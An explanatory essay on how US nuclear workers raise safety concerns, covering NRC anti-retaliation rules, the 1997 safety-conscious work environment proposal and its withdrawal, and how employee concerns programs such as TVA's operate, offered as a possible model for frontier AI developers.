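# Employee concerns programs and safety-conscious work environment rules in the US nuclear industry, and their use as a model for frontier AI developers

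## How safety concerns are raised at US nuclear plants

A worker at a US nuclear power plant who thinks something is unsafe can report it to management, to a separate company office or to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The law forbids the employer from punishing the worker for reporting it. If a company that holds an NRC license (a "licensee"), such as a plant operator, violates the agency's requirements, the NRC can fine it or modify, suspend or revoke its license. The Department of Labor handles the cases of workers who have lost pay or a job for speaking up.

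Some people propose this system as a model for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, partly because employees in both industries may see a hazard long before any outsider can, and their employer controls their careers. The nuclear rules also date back to the 1970s, so there is a record of both their failures and successes.

### Where a worker can take a concern

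Suppose a maintenance worker believes that a colleague falsified a valve test. The record shows that the valve closed within its time limit, but the worker was in the room and saw nobody run the test. If the worker is right, the valve may not close in time, and the plant also has a legal problem, because *Employee protection* (2011) and the sections after it in the Code of Federal Regulations require the records that a licensee must keep to be complete and accurate "in all material respects".

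The obvious person for a worker to tell about a safety concern is their supervisor. The NRC prefers that workers start there because the licensee has primary responsibility for safety and can usually fix a problem fastest, but workers may go straight to the NRC at any time.

The supervisor or the worker can also enter the matter in the corrective action program, the plant's ordinary system for recording, ranking and fixing problems. An entry might lead the plant to retest the valve and review other tests the same colleague signed. The program works better for equipment problems, such as a leaking seal, than for accusations, because other people at the plant may read the entry, possibly including the accused.

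A worker who distrusts their supervisor, perhaps because the supervisor told a colleague to skip a test, may prefer to go to the employee concerns program. This office receives and investigates employees' safety concerns. It is outside the line of management but is still part of the licensee, the company licensed to run the plant. No general NRC rule requires a plant to have such a program.

The worker can also go directly to the NRC. Two NRC inspectors, known as resident inspectors, work at each operating plant, so the worker may be able to raise the concern in person. The NRC also takes concerns through a telephone hotline and an email address. Any NRC employee who receives an allegation must promptly pass it to an Allegation Coordinator, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*. An allegation is an unverified assertion of impropriety or inadequacy in NRC-regulated activities.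 The worker doesn't have to prove it or give a name. The NRC may ask the licensee to evaluate a technical concern, but it promises in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program* to remove names and identifying details first. The licensee may still be able to work out who raised the concern if, for example, only one member of a four-person crew was in the room.

The NRC has its own reasons to want such reports. Its brochure for workers acknowledges that inspectors see only a sample of what happens at a plant each day, and a sample can miss a neatly falsified record. The agency's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, from March 2026, describes a 38% cut in baseline inspection hours, which the agency justifies by the improved performance of the country's reactors and by how little some inspections found. The resident inspectors will stay.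 Even if the agency is right about performance, fewer inspection hours leave more problems for workers to catch.

A worker who reports a valve that may be faulty needs the Department of Labor only if the report leads to a firing, a demotion or some other reprisal. The department does not decide whether the valve works.

### What binds a licensee and what does not

These routes do not all have the same legal force. Violating a provision can expose a licensee to a fine if it appears in one layer of US nuclear rules, while the same provision in another layer is only advice.

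| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Every employer it covers | Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act |
| Regulation | The NRC, normally after public notice and comment | Every licensee of the relevant kind | 10 CFR 50.7, on employee protection |
| Order | The NRC | The company or person it names | The 1996 order to the Millstone plant in Connecticut |
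| Policy statement | The NRC's commissioners | Nobody; it states what the agency expects | The 1996 statement on freedom to raise concerns |
| Guidance | NRC staff | Nobody; it describes practices that may help | The 2005 summary on work environments |

("10 CFR 50.7" means Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, Part 50, section 7. Part 50 covers reactors, and parallel sections cover other licensees.)

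Non-binding NRC documents can sound as firm as binding rules. The NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) says that the agency expects all licensees to maintain such an environment, "although not required by regulation", and that they need not act on the document or respond to it. Because the guidance required nothing, NRC staff did not perform a backfit analysis, which the agency ordinarily must do to justify imposing a new requirement on existing plants.

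The NRC can keep an expectation voluntary across the industry and issue an order making it mandatory at a single plant where things have gone wrong.

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. The ban on retaliation, section 50.7, was still in place in July 2026, when the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations, listed it under its old title. In September the NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules, and *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) does not list employee protection among the main changes. The NRC could in principle rewrite section 50.7, but only Congress can amend section 211.

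### The ban on retaliation

Congress first passed the ban on retaliation in 1978, as section 210 of the Energy Reorganization Act, and it is now section 211. The editorial notes to the U.S. Code's *Employee protection* section show how Congress expanded it. The original list of protected acts covered starting, testifying in or assisting official proceedings and other action under the nuclear statutes. It did not mention workers who only told their employer about a problem. Congress added them in 1992, along with workers who refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out that it is illegal, and extended the deadline for filing a complaint from 30 days to 180. The law applies to licensees, license applicants, and their contractors and subcontractors, and since 2005 it has also applied to the NRC as an employer.

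The NRC's regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, repeats the ban for reactors in slightly wider terms. It expressly protects workers who give information to the NRC as well as to their employer, and it covers possible violations of NRC requirements. It also bars any clause in an employment agreement or a settlement of a retaliation complaint that would restrict or discourage a worker from taking such information to the NRC. Licensees must post a notice of these rights where workers will see it on their way to or from work.

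A worker has to establish four things to show retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates for the Labor Department, and the NRC use nearly the same list.

The employee must have engaged in protected activity, meaning conduct for which the employer may not punish them. Reporting the valve test to a supervisor plainly qualifies, unlike a complaint about overtime pay. Vaguer safety concerns are harder to classify. In *Hoffman v. NextEra Energy* (2013), a case summarized in the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, the department's review board upheld a decision that relied on precedent about the law's catch-all clause, which required a concern to relate to nuclear safety "definitively and specifically". The board acknowledged doubts about this standard but did not resolve them.

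The employer must also have known about the activity, though OSHA counts suspicion as well. The better a worker's anonymity is protected, the harder it is to show later that a manager was reacting to the report.

An adverse action comes next. This is a change for the worse in pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Firing is the clearest example. A Labor Department poster that OSHA distributes also lists threats, intimidation and blacklisting.

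Last, the employer must have acted because of the protected activity, which is usually the hardest part to prove. In the NRC's *Millstone Units 1, 2, and 3* (1999), a review team that re-examined three retaliation investigations explained that managers rarely admit to a retaliatory motive, so investigators have to infer it from circumstances such as timing, and reasonable people can draw different inferences from the same file. The employer also nearly always offers another reason, which may be a pretext or may be real and mixed with a retaliatory one.

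When an employer has mixed motives for punishing a worker, the test under section 211 is whether the protected activity was a "contributing factor". The review team rejected a reading under which the worker would have to show that the punishment would not have happened but for the report, because this would make the report the predominant reason. It also thought that a trivial influence could not be enough. It settled on requiring that the motive be in some meaningful way an ingredient in the decision, which still leaves a good deal to judgment. The team noted that a manager's mere knowledge of the report does not meet this standard.

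Suppose the valve worker gets a poor appraisal two months after the report, and the plant blames lateness. Before the Department of Labor, the worker must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the appraisal. The employer can then escape liability only by meeting a heavier burden, which is to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have given the same appraisal anyway. Well-kept attendance records from before the report would help the plant much more than complaints about lateness that began after it.

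Under 50.7, an employer may still act against a worker who has raised a concern if it has legitimate reasons. The ban also does not cover an employee who deliberately causes a violation without direction from the employer. If the colleague who falsified the test did so without being told to and later reported it, section 211 would not protect that colleague, although the NRC considers self-reporting when it decides on a penalty.

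### Who compensates and who punishes

A worker can take a retaliation complaint to both the Department of Labor and the NRC, which have different powers. The Department of Labor can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay and to pay compensatory damages and legal costs. The NRC can fine the licensee or a contractor, issue an order, act against the license, bring charges against individual managers, and refer criminal cases to the Department of Justice. It cannot order any of the Department of Labor's remedies, so a worker may remain unemployed even if the NRC upholds the complaint and fines the company.

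Retaliation against a worker may not even lead to a fine. The Millstone review team found enough evidence of retaliation in two of its three cases but recommended no enforcement action, because the remedies the NRC had already imposed on the plant appeared to be working. That recommendation is defensible as regulation, since the aim was to fix the workplace and this was under way, but it did nothing for the people who had suffered the retaliation.

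This makes the 180-day deadline at the Department of Labor important, and it is easy to miss. The 180 days keep running even if a worker reports the reprisal to the NRC or enters the mediation that the NRC offers in some cases. The NRC advises workers considering mediation to think about filing with the Labor Department at the same time. Its question-and-answer page, last updated in 2021, says the complaint must be in writing, but the Labor Department's poster says it can be oral.

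Section 211 gives the department 30 days to investigate a complaint and 90 days from receiving it to issue an order. Since 2005, it has also allowed a worker who has waited a year without a final decision to start afresh in a federal district court, which suggests that Congress doubted the department would meet the shorter deadlines.

The law treats a worker's safety concern separately from any related retaliation claim. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the Department of Labor decides that no retaliation occurred, the NRC may not use that finding in judging whether the hazard exists.

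### Work environment and safety culture

These protections apply to people who have already raised a concern. The NRC also wants workers to be willing to raise one. It calls this condition a safety-conscious work environment, in which employees feel free to raise safety concerns with both management and the NRC without fear of retaliation. The definition goes back to the NRC's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), the policy statement in the table above. Retaliation is always unlawful, but a plant can have a poor environment without any unlawful act, for instance because reporting a problem takes an hour of paperwork and nobody hears back.

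People often use "safety-conscious work environment" interchangeably with "safety culture", and the NRC tried to separate the two in its 2005 guidance. Safety culture is the broader idea. The NRC described it in 1989 as "the necessary full attention to safety matters", and it includes putting safety ahead of production, following procedures and making conservative decisions. Willingness to raise concerns is one part of it. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* page, last updated in December 2025, still treats it as one of the traits in a 2011 policy statement on safety culture.

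A plant can have a good safety-conscious work environment but a weak safety culture, or the reverse. At one plant, the maintenance worker readily reports the valve test and the supervisor thanks them and logs it, but management delays the retest for weeks because it would mean reducing power. That plant has a decent work environment, at least on this evidence, but a weak safety culture. At another, crews follow every procedure and managers shut down the reactor at the first sign of trouble, but the worker has seen a colleague lose a promotion after complaining, so says nothing about the valve.

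## Why a safety-conscious work environment is expected but not required

The NRC considered legally requiring a safety-conscious work environment. It published draft text for a regulation in 1997 but withdrew the proposal a year later, after almost all commenters opposed it. It has relied on policy statements and guidance instead.

### The 1993 review of retaliation

In the early 1990s, nuclear workers complained that the law was not protecting them. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, later reported that workers thought the Department of Labor took far too long over some cases and objected that the NRC stayed out of a case while the department was deciding it. In July 1993, the NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior staff official, set up a team to examine whether the agency had done enough, within its authority, to let workers raise concerns without fear.

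James Lieberman, the NRC's director of enforcement, led the team of NRC managers. The team took comments from licensees, other agencies, the public and people who had brought allegations to the NRC. According to the NRC (1999), these allegers feared that the agency would release their names, heard little about the progress of their cases, and objected to its practice of referring concerns to the licensee to investigate. The team's report, *Reassessment of the NRC's Program for Protecting Allegers Against Retaliation* (Lieberman, Greeves and colleagues, 1994), usually cited as NUREG-1499, made 47 recommendations.

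The team thought the perception of retaliation might matter more to a workplace than whether retaliation had occurred. If a plant lays off an engineer for genuine budget reasons a week after the engineer complained about a pump, coworkers may still conclude that complaining is dangerous. A ban on retaliation can't fix this, because the employer has done nothing unlawful.

The team recommended a policy statement instead of a broader rule. It believed that a safety-minded workforce had to develop inside each company and was "not achievable by prescriptive requirements".

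### What the 1996 policy statement asks of licensees

The NRC's commissioners issued the statement in May 1996. They expect licensees to encourage employees to raise concerns, review the concerns promptly, rank them by importance to safety, resolve them, and tell the employees the outcome. The rest of the statement is mostly suggestions for doing this. A licensee might reward ideas that improve safety as well as those that save money, periodically ask employees whether they feel free to speak, and train supervisors to welcome bad news.

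The commissioners also want workers to have a way to raise concerns other than through their own supervisor, such as an open-door policy, an ombudsman or an employee concerns program. But the NRC let each licensee decide whether it needed one.

When an employee alleges retaliation, the commissioners expect senior managers to make sure someone at the right level reviews the disputed decision. They also expect licensees to oversee how contractors treat their workers, since the licensee remains responsible for the plant.

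The final text is less demanding than the draft the NRC (1995) published for comment. In the draft, senior managers were to become directly involved in retaliation cases, and it was "important" that licensees provide some alternative to line management. Industry commenters objected that the NRC was imposing new requirements without following the procedures for making a rule or justifying a backfit. In response, the commissioners asked senior managers only to ensure that somebody dealt with the cases, and made the alternative routes optional.

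The commissioners made one change in the other direction, deleting a sentence from the draft that said reporting a problem to the NRC would not usually relieve an employee of a duty to tell the employer. Some commenters had worried that the sentence would deter workers from going to the agency.

The statement is not binding because the commissioners did not adopt it as a regulation. It says that its expectations and suggestions "do not establish new requirements". The NRC can still punish a licensee for retaliation, but only under the existing ban.

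### The 1997 proposal

The NRC reconsidered within a year, after a review of the Millstone plant in Connecticut and allegation data from across the industry suggested that some licensees were not following the policy statement. On February 26, 1997, it asked for comments on a "standardized approach", including draft language that it could adopt as a regulation. The main argument for this approach was that repairing a damaged workplace takes much more effort than catching the damage early. Once employees widely believe that speaking up is dangerous, managers struggle to get their cooperation even in fixing the problem.

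The draft required licensees to "establish and maintain" a safety-conscious work environment, then listed its attributes. Managers would encourage employees to raise concerns and give them confidence that doing so was worthwhile. They would make clear that safety took priority over production and schedules. The plant would have a strong, independent quality assurance organization and a training program that encouraged a positive attitude to safety. People at every level would question what they saw, pay attention to detail, avoid complacency and take personal responsibility.

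An inspector can check whether a plant has a quality assurance organization. It is much harder to check whether its employees have an "inherently questioning attitude". The NRC therefore proposed to look for signs that an environment was getting worse, in five groups:

- The Department of Labor or the NRC's own investigators find that the licensee retaliated against an employee.
- They find that an employee faced a hostile work environment, or that senior managers took part in the retaliation.
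- Complaints to the NRC of harassment and intimidation rise sharply or stay high.
- Technical allegations to the NRC rise sharply or stay high, especially if employees make little use of the licensee's own channels.
- Other evidence suggests that those channels don't work, such as missing feedback, breaches of confidentiality, repeated violations or cost-cutting at the expense of safety.

(The draft rule text merged the first two groups, so it listed four.)

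The combination in the fourth group is more informative than a raw count of allegations. Workers who bring 30 problems to the NRC and 300 to the employee concerns program in a year may just be reporting a lot, but if they bring 30 to the NRC and only two to the company, they probably distrust the company. The NRC acknowledged that any single indicator could be ambiguous and said its senior managers would judge the indicators together.

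If the executive director for operations decided that a licensee had failed to maintain a safety-conscious work environment, the NRC could order one or more of four standard remedies: creating an employee concerns program, commissioning an independent survey of the workforce with periodic follow-ups, setting up an independent group to oversee the work environment, or adopting a holding period for employees who alleged retaliation. The NRC could also impose fines. Licensees in good standing would not have to adopt any of the four remedies.

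The NRC had not decided what legal form the approach should take. A regulation would make a safety-conscious work environment a legal duty and tie it to a licensee's fitness to run the plant. The NRC could instead put the same criteria in its Enforcement Policy or a separate policy statement, which would not bind licensees but would show them what the agency was watching for and what it might order. The NRC thought either form would reduce litigation, because an order that followed published criteria would look less arbitrary than one devised for a single plant.

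The agency also asked about a tougher alternative that would require every licensee, whatever its record, to adopt a holding period and survey its workforce periodically. It was doubtful because the costs might exceed the benefits at plants where retaliation was rare.

### How the holding period would have worked

During a holding period, an employee who complains of retaliation keeps their pay and benefits while others examine the complaint. The idea came from the 1993–94 review. The 1996 policy statement mentioned it as an option for licensees, while the 1997 proposal would have let the NRC order a licensee to adopt it.

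Suppose that a plant under such an order dismisses a maintenance worker who had reported a falsified valve test, and gives lateness as the reason. The sequence of events below follows the NRC's proposal, but the dates are invented.

| Day | What happens | Pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The plant dismisses the worker. | Stop |
| 3 | The worker complains to the plant of retaliation and accepts the holding period. | Resume |
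| 3–45 | The plant investigates, reconsiders the dismissal and negotiates with the worker. | Continue |
| 45 | The plant tells the worker that the dismissal stands. | Continue for two weeks |
| 55 | The worker files a complaint with the Department of Labor. | Continue |
| 145 | The department's local office issues a finding based on its investigation. | Holding period ends |

The worker would receive 142 days' pay, or about $23,000 on a salary of $60,000. The plant would not have to return the worker to the same job. It could offer another post or paid leave, and paid leave would be the obvious choice if it believed the worker's presence was unsafe. The worker could also refuse the arrangement.

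If the worker missed the two-week window, the pay would stop on day 59, but the worker could still file with the department until the ordinary 180-day deadline.

If the department's office finds for the plant, the worker keeps the money. The NRC conceded that this might look unfair to the employer. But few people would accept $23,000 if they might have to pay it all back, and the NRC thought the holding period would not work if employees faced that risk.

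If the office finds for the worker, the plant should return them to their old position without harming their career. A plant that does so, and has paid them throughout, would not face a further charge of retaliation for having kept them out of the job. But the plant could contest the finding, and at the time the department could order temporary reinstatement only after an administrative law judge had ruled. A worker could therefore lose their income while waiting for the judge's ruling, even though the office had found in their favor. The NRC was considering legislation to close this gap.

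The NRC's main concern was the effect on the dismissed worker's colleagues. They would see that someone who had complained was still being paid, and that management had not prejudged the dispute. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, replied that a colleague's pay during a dispute was unlikely to affect whether other workers felt free to speak. Neither side offered data. I find the NRC's view more plausible on at least one point, because losing a salary is one of the more visible things that can happen to a colleague.

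### The 31 comments

The NRC received 31 comments. Callan (1997), then the NRC's executive director for operations, listed the commenters in *Resolution of Public Comments in Response to Request for Public Comments*. Eighteen comments came from companies that operated reactors, and NEI appears on the list twice. A state, a public interest group and a union each sent one. Most of the commenters endorsed NEI's position, which is unsurprising because most of the comments came from reactor operators.

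NEI argued that the indicators were too subjective to enforce. The NRC would in effect be regulating employees' state of mind, and two inspectors could disagree about the same plant. Complaints of retaliation might rise because a company was cutting jobs, even if it treated people properly. A holding period could raise them further, since workers who complained would continue to be paid. NEI also pointed out that if the NRC treated allegations as a mark against a licensee, it might penalize a company whose workers felt free to approach the agency. Managers might then become more hostile to workers who went to the NRC.

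NEI also argued on legal grounds that the NRC had no jurisdiction over how a company managed its workforce in this way. The NRC had acknowledged in a 1982 agreement with the Department of Labor, and again in its own 1994 review, that compensating individual workers was the department's job. NEI regarded the holding period as a form of compensation that an employer would have to pay before anyone had found it at fault. It also expected employees to file baseless complaints to get the money.

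The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a group that often criticizes the nuclear industry, also opposed the proposal, though it took no position on the holding period. David Lochbaum, its nuclear safety engineer, wrote that a few plants had developed serious problems because their owners and the NRC had both ignored clear warnings. He noted that one licensee had paid six-figure fines over harassment in three of the four years before its plants went on the NRC's watch list. He thought the NRC already had enough information and authority and needed to use them.

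UCS also doubted that a rule could produce the right attitudes. Even the worst offender could put up posters and announce an open-door policy, but its workers would judge the policy by what happened to people who used it. UCS suggested that the NRC ask everyone who brought it an allegation why they had not used the company's channels, or why those channels had failed. The answers would have given the agency direct evidence about the work environment without a new rule.

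The only union to comment, Local 97 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, supported the proposal as written because it considered the existing regulations inadequate. Illinois's Department of Nuclear Safety preferred less formal guidance over a rule. Another commenter, Cheney & Associates, thought the proposal resembled earlier strategies that had failed because neither the government nor the companies respected them. It wanted criminal penalties for workers who failed to report a problem they had identified.

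### Whether the NRC's reasons for withdrawing hold up

The NRC dropped the proposal in February 1998. Its *Safety-Conscious Work Environment; Withdrawal of Proposal* (1998) gives three main reasons: the agency needed flexibility to treat each plant differently, its existing requirements and policies were sufficient, and a compulsory holding period raised legal problems and could be abused.

The argument from flexibility is weak because the draft was already flexible. It provided that the NRC "may" require a remedy, listed the remedies as examples, and let the agency decide what the indicators meant in context. In the withdrawal notice, the NRC complained that many commenters had mistaken the indicators for fixed tests. A better objection would have been that the draft was too vague for a licensee to know when it was in violation.

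The claim that existing requirements were sufficient is partly right. The NRC had ordered Millstone's owner to set up independent oversight in October 1996 without any rule on work environments. It could also punish retaliation and cite a plant for failing to identify and correct conditions that affected quality. But the NRC can usually see these violations only after the environment has failed. If everyone at a plant is too frightened to mention a faulty valve, the NRC may have nothing to cite until someone finds it. Callan acknowledged in a footnote that a safety-conscious work environment "is not an enforceable requirement", although the NRC can take enforcement action over some results of its failure.

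The NRC still wanted to intervene earlier. It still planned to use indicators in its assessments of plants, and it was studying whether a survey could detect a deteriorating environment. It could also respond with meetings, inspections or a chilling effect letter, in which it tells a licensee that its workers appear afraid to speak. The agency therefore kept most of the monitoring it had proposed, but did not require licensees to maintain a safety-conscious work environment.

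The legal doubts about the holding period were serious, because the NRC's 1994 review had concluded that the agency could not order a personal remedy for an employee. The NRC could have argued that the payments were meant to reassure the rest of the workforce, but a court might have treated them as a personal remedy because the employee received the money. The risk of abuse was a weaker reason for the withdrawal. The agency had considered that risk in 1997 and judged that the benefits clearly outweighed it at plants with serious problems. The withdrawal notice cites no new evidence of abuse.

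None of this explains why the NRC withdrew the whole package. The objections to judging attitudes don't apply to a rule requiring every large plant to have an employee concerns program or to survey its workers every two years, because an inspector could easily check either one. Such a rule might have done little good, as UCS warned, since a licensee can run a useless program. But it would have been enforceable, and it would not have depended on the NRC's authority over pay.

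Later allegation counts give the decision some support. The NRC received 41% fewer allegations in fiscal year 1999 than in 1997, and its staff mainly credited better line managers and employee concerns programs, which licensees had improved without a new rule. The evidence is ambiguous because allegations also fall when workers are afraid or have given up on the regulator, and NEI had argued in 1997 that these counts were a poor guide to a plant's work environment.

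### The petition to train managers

UCS soon asked for a narrower rule. In August 1999, Lochbaum filed a petition (docket number PRM-30-62) asking the NRC to require licensees to train all their managers, from first-line supervisors to company officers, in the law against retaliation.

He wanted to make individual managers accountable. The NRC can act against a person who commits deliberate misconduct, but a manager who punishes a worker for reporting a problem may claim not to have known the law. A manager who had taken the training would find that harder to claim.

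The NRC received 153 comment letters on the petition. With Lochbaum's agreement, it passed the issue to a task group that was already reviewing how the agency handled retaliation. The NRC denied the petition in April 2004, nearly five years after he filed it. The NRC (2004) explained that a training record alone would not prove that a manager had acted deliberately. It considered its existing regulations adequate and promised guidance on training instead.

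This answers a stronger claim than Lochbaum needed to make. Training records can rebut a manager's claim that they had never heard of the rule, even though the records can't prove what the manager intended. Compliance with the requirement would also have been easy to check. But the NRC may have been right that the requirement would rarely change the outcome of a case, because a manager can admit to knowing the law and still insist that the employee was fired for lateness.

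### The 2005 guidance

The promised guidance appeared in August 2005 as Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-18, which describes a safety-conscious work environment as expected but not required.

The industry opposed even this. In *Proposed Generic Communication; Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment*, Dugger (2004) wrote on NEI's behalf that inspectors might treat the suggestions as a de facto standard. A plant's operator would then have to explain why the plant lacked a recommended practice, whatever the document's legal status.

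Dugger also quoted a 2002 speech by Richard Meserve, then the NRC's chairman, who saw a "paradox" in regulating safety culture. Meserve feared that if the agency set a minimum, licensees might settle for it and stop looking for better methods. That is a reasonable objection to detailed instructions on how to run a survey or talk to an employee, but a weaker one to a basic duty, since a licensee that already does more has no obvious reason to cut back.

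*The NRC Staff's Response to Comments on the Draft Guidance Document* records that seven commenters feared the guidance would become a de facto standard. One commenter instead wanted guidance that all plants would have to follow. The staff replied that no NRC guidance document imposes requirements. They then weakened the draft further, replacing much of the language about what licensees "should" do and letting each company decide which disciplinary actions senior managers ought to review.

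The staff also promised that inspectors would not use the document to assess a licensee's performance. The NRC repeated this promise in the final version, but continued to look for work-environment problems in allegation data and inspection findings. So inspectors can't fault a plant merely for disregarding the guidance. The NRC issued the guidance anyway because it "continues to note weakness" in work environments at every type of facility it regulates. That is hard to reconcile with the confidence it expressed in 1998, when it withdrew the proposed rule.

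### The 2011 safety culture policy

In 2009, Hanford Challenge, a watchdog group concerned with the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, petitioned the Department of Energy to adopt the NRC's guidelines as a regulation for the department's own nuclear facilities. The NRC had declined to impose such a regulation on its own licensees. The department refused the petition in November 2010. In its Federal Register notice (2010), it called the idea redundant because it already had rules against retaliation, an employee concerns program and a procedure for differing professional opinions. It admitted that these rules could be "diverse and confusing", and created a website to explain them.

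The NRC was by then working on a broader policy, the *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011). It defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviors that result when leaders and individuals together put safety ahead of competing goals. It lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including personal accountability, continuous learning and a questioning attitude. The sixth is a safety-conscious work environment. The policy applies to reactor operators and to other organizations, including hospitals that use radioactive materials and companies that supply safety-related parts.

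One commenter asked how the NRC would "enforce" the policy. The agency replied that policy statements are not enforceable. It could have started a rulemaking, but it believed a policy statement would engage the people concerned more effectively. One difficulty was the variety of organizations, since a practice that suits a reactor with hundreds of workers may make no sense in a small clinic. The NRC also said it had not developed the traits for use in inspections and would not monitor an organization's values.

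Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocked the NRC for declaring a positive safety culture important without requiring one. He wrote that a plant with none of the nine traits was as acceptable to the NRC as a plant with all of them. This is an exaggeration, because a plant with none of the traits would almost certainly violate other requirements. His criticism is also in some tension with UCS's opposition to a rule in 1997, although that opposition depended on the NRC rigorously enforcing its existing rules.

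In May 2026, the NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* page still described the 2011 policy as an expectation, though the agency's wholesale revision of its regulations could affect the policy. The NRC can normally change or withdraw a policy statement without the public notice and comment required to repeal a regulation, so an expectation is easier to abandon than a regulation, as well as harder to enforce.

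## How an employee concerns program works

No Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule specifies how to run an employee concerns program, so programs differ from company to company. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) publishes an industry guide, NEI 97-05. In 2004, NRC staff compared it with their own draft advice and noted that NEI's guide focused on making the concerns program effective, while the NRC's draft covered every process a plant uses to find and fix problems. NEI's guide also lacked advice on detecting and preventing retaliation.

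Much of the public detail about a working program comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility whose three nuclear plants are Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar. TVA promised the NRC in 1986 that its inspector general would review the program periodically, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Concerns Resolution Program* (2006). Few other companies have had outsiders read their case files and publish the results. TVA may be worse than average, since the NRC put it under an order about employee protection in 2009.

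### From the first report to an answer

Suppose the maintenance worker who suspects a falsified valve test goes to the program. The NRC suggests offering several ways in, such as walk-in visits, a hotline and a drop box. The location of the office matters too. Workers need to know where it is, but if the door faces the canteen, everyone at lunch can see who goes in. (Some plants have used an ombudsman, as Davis-Besse in Ohio did.)

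The worker can report anonymously or give their name to program staff, who promise to keep it confidential. Anonymity makes it hard for an investigator to ask follow-up questions. Duke Energy, another nuclear operator, deals with this through a hotline hosted by an outside firm. Each person gets a report number, chooses a PIN, and can check after three to five business days for a reply or questions, according to the company's *Nuclear Employee Concerns Program* page. UCOR, an Energy Department contractor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, suggests writing from a made-up email address outside its network.

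The details of a report can still reveal which worker made it. An investigator could ask for the records of every valve tested that month so the request doesn't point to one crew.

Meanwhile, somebody has to find out quickly whether the valve works. In an operability review, the plant decides whether equipment can still perform its safety function. In a reportability review, it decides whether it has to notify the NRC. The NRC's nonbinding 2005 guidance says that concerns brought to the program "must" get both reviews where appropriate, just like entries in the corrective action program. Its wording on screening in general is softer, since the draft said the process "should include" the two reviews and the final version says "may include". In practice, program staff need to give the control room the valve's number without revealing the worker's name.

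The staff must also classify each case. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Employee Concerns* (2016) describes four classes that TVA used.

| Class | What it covered | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | An alleged safety or quality problem, retaliation, a differing opinion on safety, or a case referred by an agency such as the NRC | 45 days |
| Rapid Resolution | A matter the staff could settle with little effort | No set goal, but staff considered upgrading it if it would take more than 15 days |
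| Referral | A matter for another office, such as human resources | No set goal |
| Contact | A conversation after which the person wanted no action | Not applicable |

The valve test would be a Concern. But these classes depend more on the subject of a complaint than on how dangerous the problem is, and 45 days is a long time to leave a faulty valve in service. The NRC suggests using safety as a primary factor in deciding how soon and how thoroughly to investigate. A valve that may not close in an accident should be investigated before a missing signature on a spare part's paperwork.

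The investigator might compare the signed test record with the plant computer's log of valve movements, then interview the crew. Complaints about managers are usually harder to settle. NRC records include excerpts from a TVA program investigation of a director whose employees believed that disagreeing with the director got them written up. The investigators did not substantiate retaliation but concluded that the director's behavior could create a workplace "not conducive to raising safety concerns". It is useful that a concerns program can report this, because the Department of Labor has no remedy for a manager who frightens people without breaking the law.

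Such a finding is useful only if somebody acts on it, and TVA's program was weak at following up. The inspector general's auditors sampled 50 of the 371 cases that the program closed in fiscal years 2013 and 2014. They judged the investigation reasonable in 46 and could not judge the other four because the files contained too little information. Eleven of the 50 files noted a need for follow-up but contained either no response to the referral or no record of action on the program's recommendation. The program's staff had already concluded that their procedure was not specific enough about who had to respond and by when. Eight of the ten Concern cases in the sample also missed the 45-day goal, taking between 48 and 155 days.

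The NRC suggests keeping the worker informed, particularly if the inquiry will take longer than expected, and explaining what the plant proposes to do. Privacy limits what the company can share. The worker could learn that the valve had passed a retest, but perhaps not that the colleague had been suspended. A company may also offer an appeal, for example through mediation or a procedure for differing professional opinions. The NRC has encouraged licensees to set up their own dispute resolution alongside their concerns programs.

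Program staff may notice a pattern across cases, such as five complaints about one supervisor, so the NRC suggests that they send senior managers regular analyses of their data. TVA's staff gave site managers informal monthly reports. The staff misstated the number of new case files in four of the nine written reports for Browns Ferry and nine of the 23 for Sequoyah, so managers at those plants could not have relied on the trends.

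### Contractors, departing workers and proposed dismissals

Many people at nuclear plants work for contractors. Duke Energy opens its program to contingent workers as well as employees, according to its *Nuclear Safety Concerns* page. At TVA in 2006, the contractors Bechtel and Stone & Webster ran their own programs under TVA's oversight. This arrangement gives a contractor's employee two places to raise a concern, though both offices depend on companies with an interest in the job.

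In 2004, the NRC's draft advice on contractors drew the objection that a licensee that got involved in a contractor's employment decisions would encroach on the contractor's management and might become legally liable. NRC staff replied that the agency had long held licensees responsible for compliance at their plants, whoever did the work.

Exit interviews can catch concerns that people were afraid to raise while working at the plant. The NRC suggests arranging to tell departing workers how their concern turned out if they want to know. Exit interviews are optional for most licensees, but NRC orders require TVA to offer employees exit interviews with program staff, according to the agency's 2019 *Responses to Questions* from Senator Edward Markey. But a contractor who hopes to return for the next refueling may still keep quiet, and any concerns they do reveal may be months old.

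Senior managers can also review a proposed dismissal before it happens. The NRC suggests that they check the four elements of retaliation, then look for signs of a pretext. If the valve worker's last three appraisals were good, others have kept their jobs after similar lateness, and the supervisor wants the worker dismissed by Friday, the reviewers should find out why.

A dismissal can pass this review and still frighten the worker's colleagues. The NRC therefore suggests separately assessing how the workforce will see the dismissal. Managers might postpone it while they investigate further, or explain the decision to staff as far as privacy allows.

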